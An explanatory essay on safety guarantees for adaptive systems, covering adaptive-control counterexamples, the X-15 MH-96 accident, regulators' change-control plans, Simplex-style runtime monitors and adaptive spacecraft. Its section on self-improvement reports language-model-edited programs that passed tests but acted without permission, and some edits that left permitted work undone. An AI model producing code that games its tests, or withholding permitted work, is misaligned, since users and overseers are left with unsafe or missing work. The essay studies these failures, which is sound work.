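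Rohrs and his colleagues then added a motor with a slight lag, which the controller's designer had supposedly left out. The motor's output v follows v″ + 30v′ + 229v = 229u. With this motor and a fixed gain k, the machine is stable only if

229 + 458k < 31 × 259,

which means that k has to stay below about 17.

*Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) simulates a controller that adjusts its own gain. The machine has to follow a command that goes up and down about 2.6 times a second. At that frequency the motor and machine together lag half a cycle behind, so the output falls when the command rises. The adjustment rule responds to the resulting error by raising the gain. The gain climbed for 23 minutes before it reached a ceiling that Hussain and colleagues had imposed. When they removed the ceiling, the system became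 unstable, well after a ten-minute test would have ended.

Annaswamy and Fradkov describe two kinds of remedy from the 1980s. One keeps the adjustment rule but varies the commands enough to reveal how the machine behaves. This can conflict with smooth operation, since the controller may have to disturb the machine to learn about it. The other changes the rule, for example by adding a ceiling on the gain. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) claims only that such changes "definitely enlarge the set of situations which can be handled".

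To set the ceiling, a designer has to know roughly how unstable the machine could be and how slow its motor is. The ceiling of 16.7 in the simulation was high enough for the controller to work and just low enough for that motor, but it might have been too high for a slower one. Hussain and colleagues prove only that the error stays within some limit. In one of their simulations, with a constant command, the system was still cycling when the run ended.

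### The X-15

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. Pilots steered it with movable surfaces on the tail, which had almost no effect in the thin air at the top of a flight but a strong effect lower down. The third aircraft, the X-15-3, therefore had an adaptive control system, the MH-96, which adjusted its gains automatically.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took off for his seventh X-15 flight, according to NASA. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct what followed in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after the X-15 dropped from its carrier aircraft, the motor of a scientific experiment began to produce electric arcs, which disturbed the plane's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on, and Adams reported them. Ground control acknowledged the report but kept telling him the flight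 looked good.

The plane drifted sideways near the top of its climb and then went into a spin. It came out after three turns, upside down and diving. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits, as fast as they could move. The oscillation broke the aircraft apart within 17 seconds, and Adams died.

The adaptive system didn't start the accident. Managers did not consider the experiment critical to the flight, so they had not required tests of it under flight conditions. Adams's main instrument had two modes that were easy to confuse, and he had no reliable backup for the failed computer. Barshi and colleagues think he would very probably have survived if ground control had ended the mission when the warnings appeared. But they attribute the break-up to the oscillation, which they think he could probably have prevented by switching off the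 MH-96 when he took manual control.

Engineers already knew that the system tended to oscillate at or near its maximum gain. A NASA report on its 65 flights also mentions that the limited speed of the control surfaces caused problems during development. A surface that can't move as fast as the controller commands lags behind, as the motor does in the counterexample. The accident therefore came from a known weakness that became fatal in an unexpected combination of events.

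The same report rates the system as highly reliable and credits it with better handling on re-entry, when conditions changed most. Pilots generally did not notice when electronic parts failed, because backup parts and the adaptive gains compensated. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call the Flight 3-65 accident the only one in aerospace to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the failure in a detailed simulation and offered a design they call provably correct.

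### What any guarantee depends on

A proof about an adaptive controller, like one about ordinary software, covers only the machine and surroundings that the engineer described. That description omitted the steady wind and the slow motor.

The specification of what the machine should do can also be incomplete. In the wind example, the tilt approached zero as the engineer had specified, but the gain, which the specification left out, grew without limit.

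Rueß and Burton point out that safety authorities usually require a correct and complete specification before a system enters service. Traditional safety engineering also relies on a responsible person who can take over. Neither suits a machine that must act on its own, faster than a person can react, in surroundings nobody can fully describe.

An engineer can partly address this by proving a guarantee for a wider class of machines and disturbances, as in the remedies of the 1980s. But she still has to describe that class, so an unknown unknown can fall outside it.

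### Selection keeps whatever passes

A system that improves by selection is also hard to guarantee because selection keeps any variant that passes the test, even one that passes for a reason the designer did not intend.

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how such variants survive. They started with small, correct programs that check a user's permission before acting. Language models then edited the programs over many generations, usually to make them more efficient, and a selection rule determined which versions were kept.

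One edit reduced the program's work by storing the result of a permission check and repeating the check only when the version number of the user's access token (a digital pass) changed. This passed every test. Zhang and colleagues then introduced a new kind of permission that depended on someone else's approval. If that person withdrew approval, the version number stayed the same, so the edited program kept acting without permission. The original program still worked because it checked every time. Of 24 programs edited by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 were unsafe once the new kind of permission was introduced. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to leave permitted work undone, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct.

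In another trial, with 48 separate histories, the system kept an archive of old versions and their test scores. Zhang and colleagues compared continuing to use the old scores with retesting the archive under the new rules. The table shows the results after 60 edits, on the main tests and on a separate set that the selection process never used.

| Scores used for selection | Unsafe, main tests | Fully correct, main tests | Unsafe, separate tests | Fully correct, separate tests |
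|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Refreshed scores | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

In all 22 unsafe histories, the archive already held a correct program, but the unsafe one still ranked higher on the old scores. The same 22 unsafe programs were still in place after 100 edits. Natural selection avoids this mistake because each generation has to survive in current conditions, whereas an archive can preserve a high score long after the conditions that produced it have gone.

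Unsafe programs also survived because one selection rule kept the current program running after it failed the tests if all the proposed replacements failed too. Returning to the original program restored safety in every such case, but only because the original still worked. After a different change, every program in the archive failed, and the safe response was to stop until an editor produced one that passed.

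Repairs also worked better when they started from the original program instead of the failed version. Of 42 programs that had already failed, 14 were still unsafe after six generations of editing the failed version, compared with one when the original was edited. This advantage was much larger for some language models than for others.

Adaptation still brought benefits with these precautions in place. In the main study, two of the safer methods ended with fully correct programs that needed over 43 percent fewer resources to run, not counting the tests. Both methods tested every new version fully, and one also went back to an older version that passed the current tests when necessary. But all the tasks were small, they started from correct programs, and somebody supplied the new rules and matching tests as soon as conditions changed. With an unknown unknown, nobody would have written those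 tests yet. Tests can miss faults even when the change is known, as happened with the five programs that passed the main tests but failed the separate ones.

### What regulators allow

Aviation authorities have mostly dealt with these difficulties by asking that learning stop before approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that engineers train and then freeze, but not models that continue to learn in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing and needs a different kind of safety assurance.

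The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device manufacturers get approval in advance for some changes to their products. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the agency finalised guidance on AI devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and how the company will develop and test them. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time. For instance, it might retrain a program that reads heart scans on images from a new type of scanner, as long as the program still meets the accuracy limits in the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

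The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems. A provider normally needs a new assessment after substantially modifying a system, but changes it planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The Act also requires providers of systems that continue to learn to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become part of the data it later learns from. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

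These plans make routine improvement easier by letting a system change in ways that somebody foresaw, but they exclude responses that nobody planned. Regulators have good reason for this limit, because they can't assess a change that no one has described. However, it may make a device slow to adapt in an emergency.

### A simpler controller in reserve

Engineers don't have to prove anything about the adaptive part if they let it run the machine only within a region they know to be safe. A monitor detects when the machine nears the edge of that region, and a simple, verified controller takes over before the machine crosses it. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed an arrangement of this kind, called Simplex, in the 1990s.

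The simple controller must be able to keep the machine in the safe region from any point inside it. Rueß and Burton write this condition for an emergency brake as EB(S) ⊆ S, where S is the set of safe states and EB(S) is the set of states the brake can lead to from them. If the condition holds and the monitor switches in time, the machine stays safe whatever the adaptive controller learns, even if what it learns is wrong.

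Suppose an adaptive controller drives a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the simple controller can only brake. On a dry road the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs

20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres

to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the adaptive controller might accelerate between checks, so the engineers need to allow nearly 3 metres more. The monitor therefore has to hand over control when the obstacle is about 28 metres away.

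On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, and stopping would take about 105 metres. If the monitor still intervened only 28 metres from the obstacle, the car could hit it at over 17 metres per second, or about 60 kilometres an hour. This could happen even with the simple controller working perfectly, because the safe region would be wrong.

So the engineers still need explicit theory to choose the safe region and design the monitor. They have to know how brakes work, which roads the car might use and how well its sensors measure distance. They could assume ice everywhere, but then the car would usually brake much earlier than it needed to. Letting the car estimate the road's grip as it drives would save time in good weather, but the safe region would then depend on a learned estimate, which would need its own guarantee.

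The X-15 had a fallback of sorts, since Adams could have switched off the MH-96. But he had to recognise the danger himself, with unreliable instruments and too much else to do. An automatic monitor that relied on the same faulty data could have missed the danger too.

Safe regions are also much harder to define for some machines than for others. In *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025) describes software for small drones that checks whether a drone is stable, then steadies it, makes it circle or lands it where it is. These fallbacks are sensible over an empty field, but landing on the spot is dangerous over a motorway. Mahdavi Hezavehi also finds that the methods self-adapting software uses to choose adjustments rarely account for risk. Most consider only the expected benefit, or the benefit and the cost.

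### Where nobody can step in

A rule that forbids adaptation can be dangerous too, if the machine is certain to meet something its designers did not expect. Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Planetary Exploration 3.0* that this is normal in space. When the OSIRIS-REx spacecraft photographed the asteroid Bennu, the surface was much rockier than expected, which made the planned method of guiding the touchdown too risky. When the Perseverance rover first drilled for a sample on Mars, the rock crumbled to powder.

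NASA has learned about Mars through 22 missions, each designed with knowledge from earlier ones. Repeating this process at Saturn would take centuries, because a single trip lasts about ten years. Ono and colleagues therefore want one spacecraft to do the work of several missions, changing its own behaviour as it learns what a new world is like.

The OSIRIS-REx team replaced the planned guidance with an experimental method based on camera images. Engineers on Earth had time to make this change. A radio signal from near Neptune takes about four hours to reach Earth, so a spacecraft that got into trouble while landing there would have to find its own solution.

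Whether adaptation is worth the loss of a guarantee depends on how likely a surprise is. Suppose a fixed lander succeeds 99 percent of the time on the surface its designers expected but only 5 percent of the time on any other, while an adaptive lander succeeds 80 percent of the time on any surface. The fixed lander is the better choice only if the designers have more than about an 80 percent chance of being right about the surface. For a moon that no spacecraft has visited, nobody has a sound way to estimate that chance.

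The consequences of failure also differ. Losing a probe wastes money and years of work, but an airliner failure can kill passengers who relied on its certification. Deep-space missions can therefore reasonably accept adaptation without a full guarantee, but they are a poor precedent for airliners.

Adaptation has limits there too, because new software can't supply equipment the craft doesn't carry. The Cassini spacecraft discovered a plume of water from Saturn's moon Enceladus and later flew through it several times. But its instruments could analyse only small molecules, because nobody had expected to search there for signs of life. Ono and colleagues propose carrying more general-purpose equipment, such as antennas and instruments that software can reconfigure. Their plan, still only a proposal, starts with simple tasks such as taking pictures from orbit before the craft tries to drill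 or move around.
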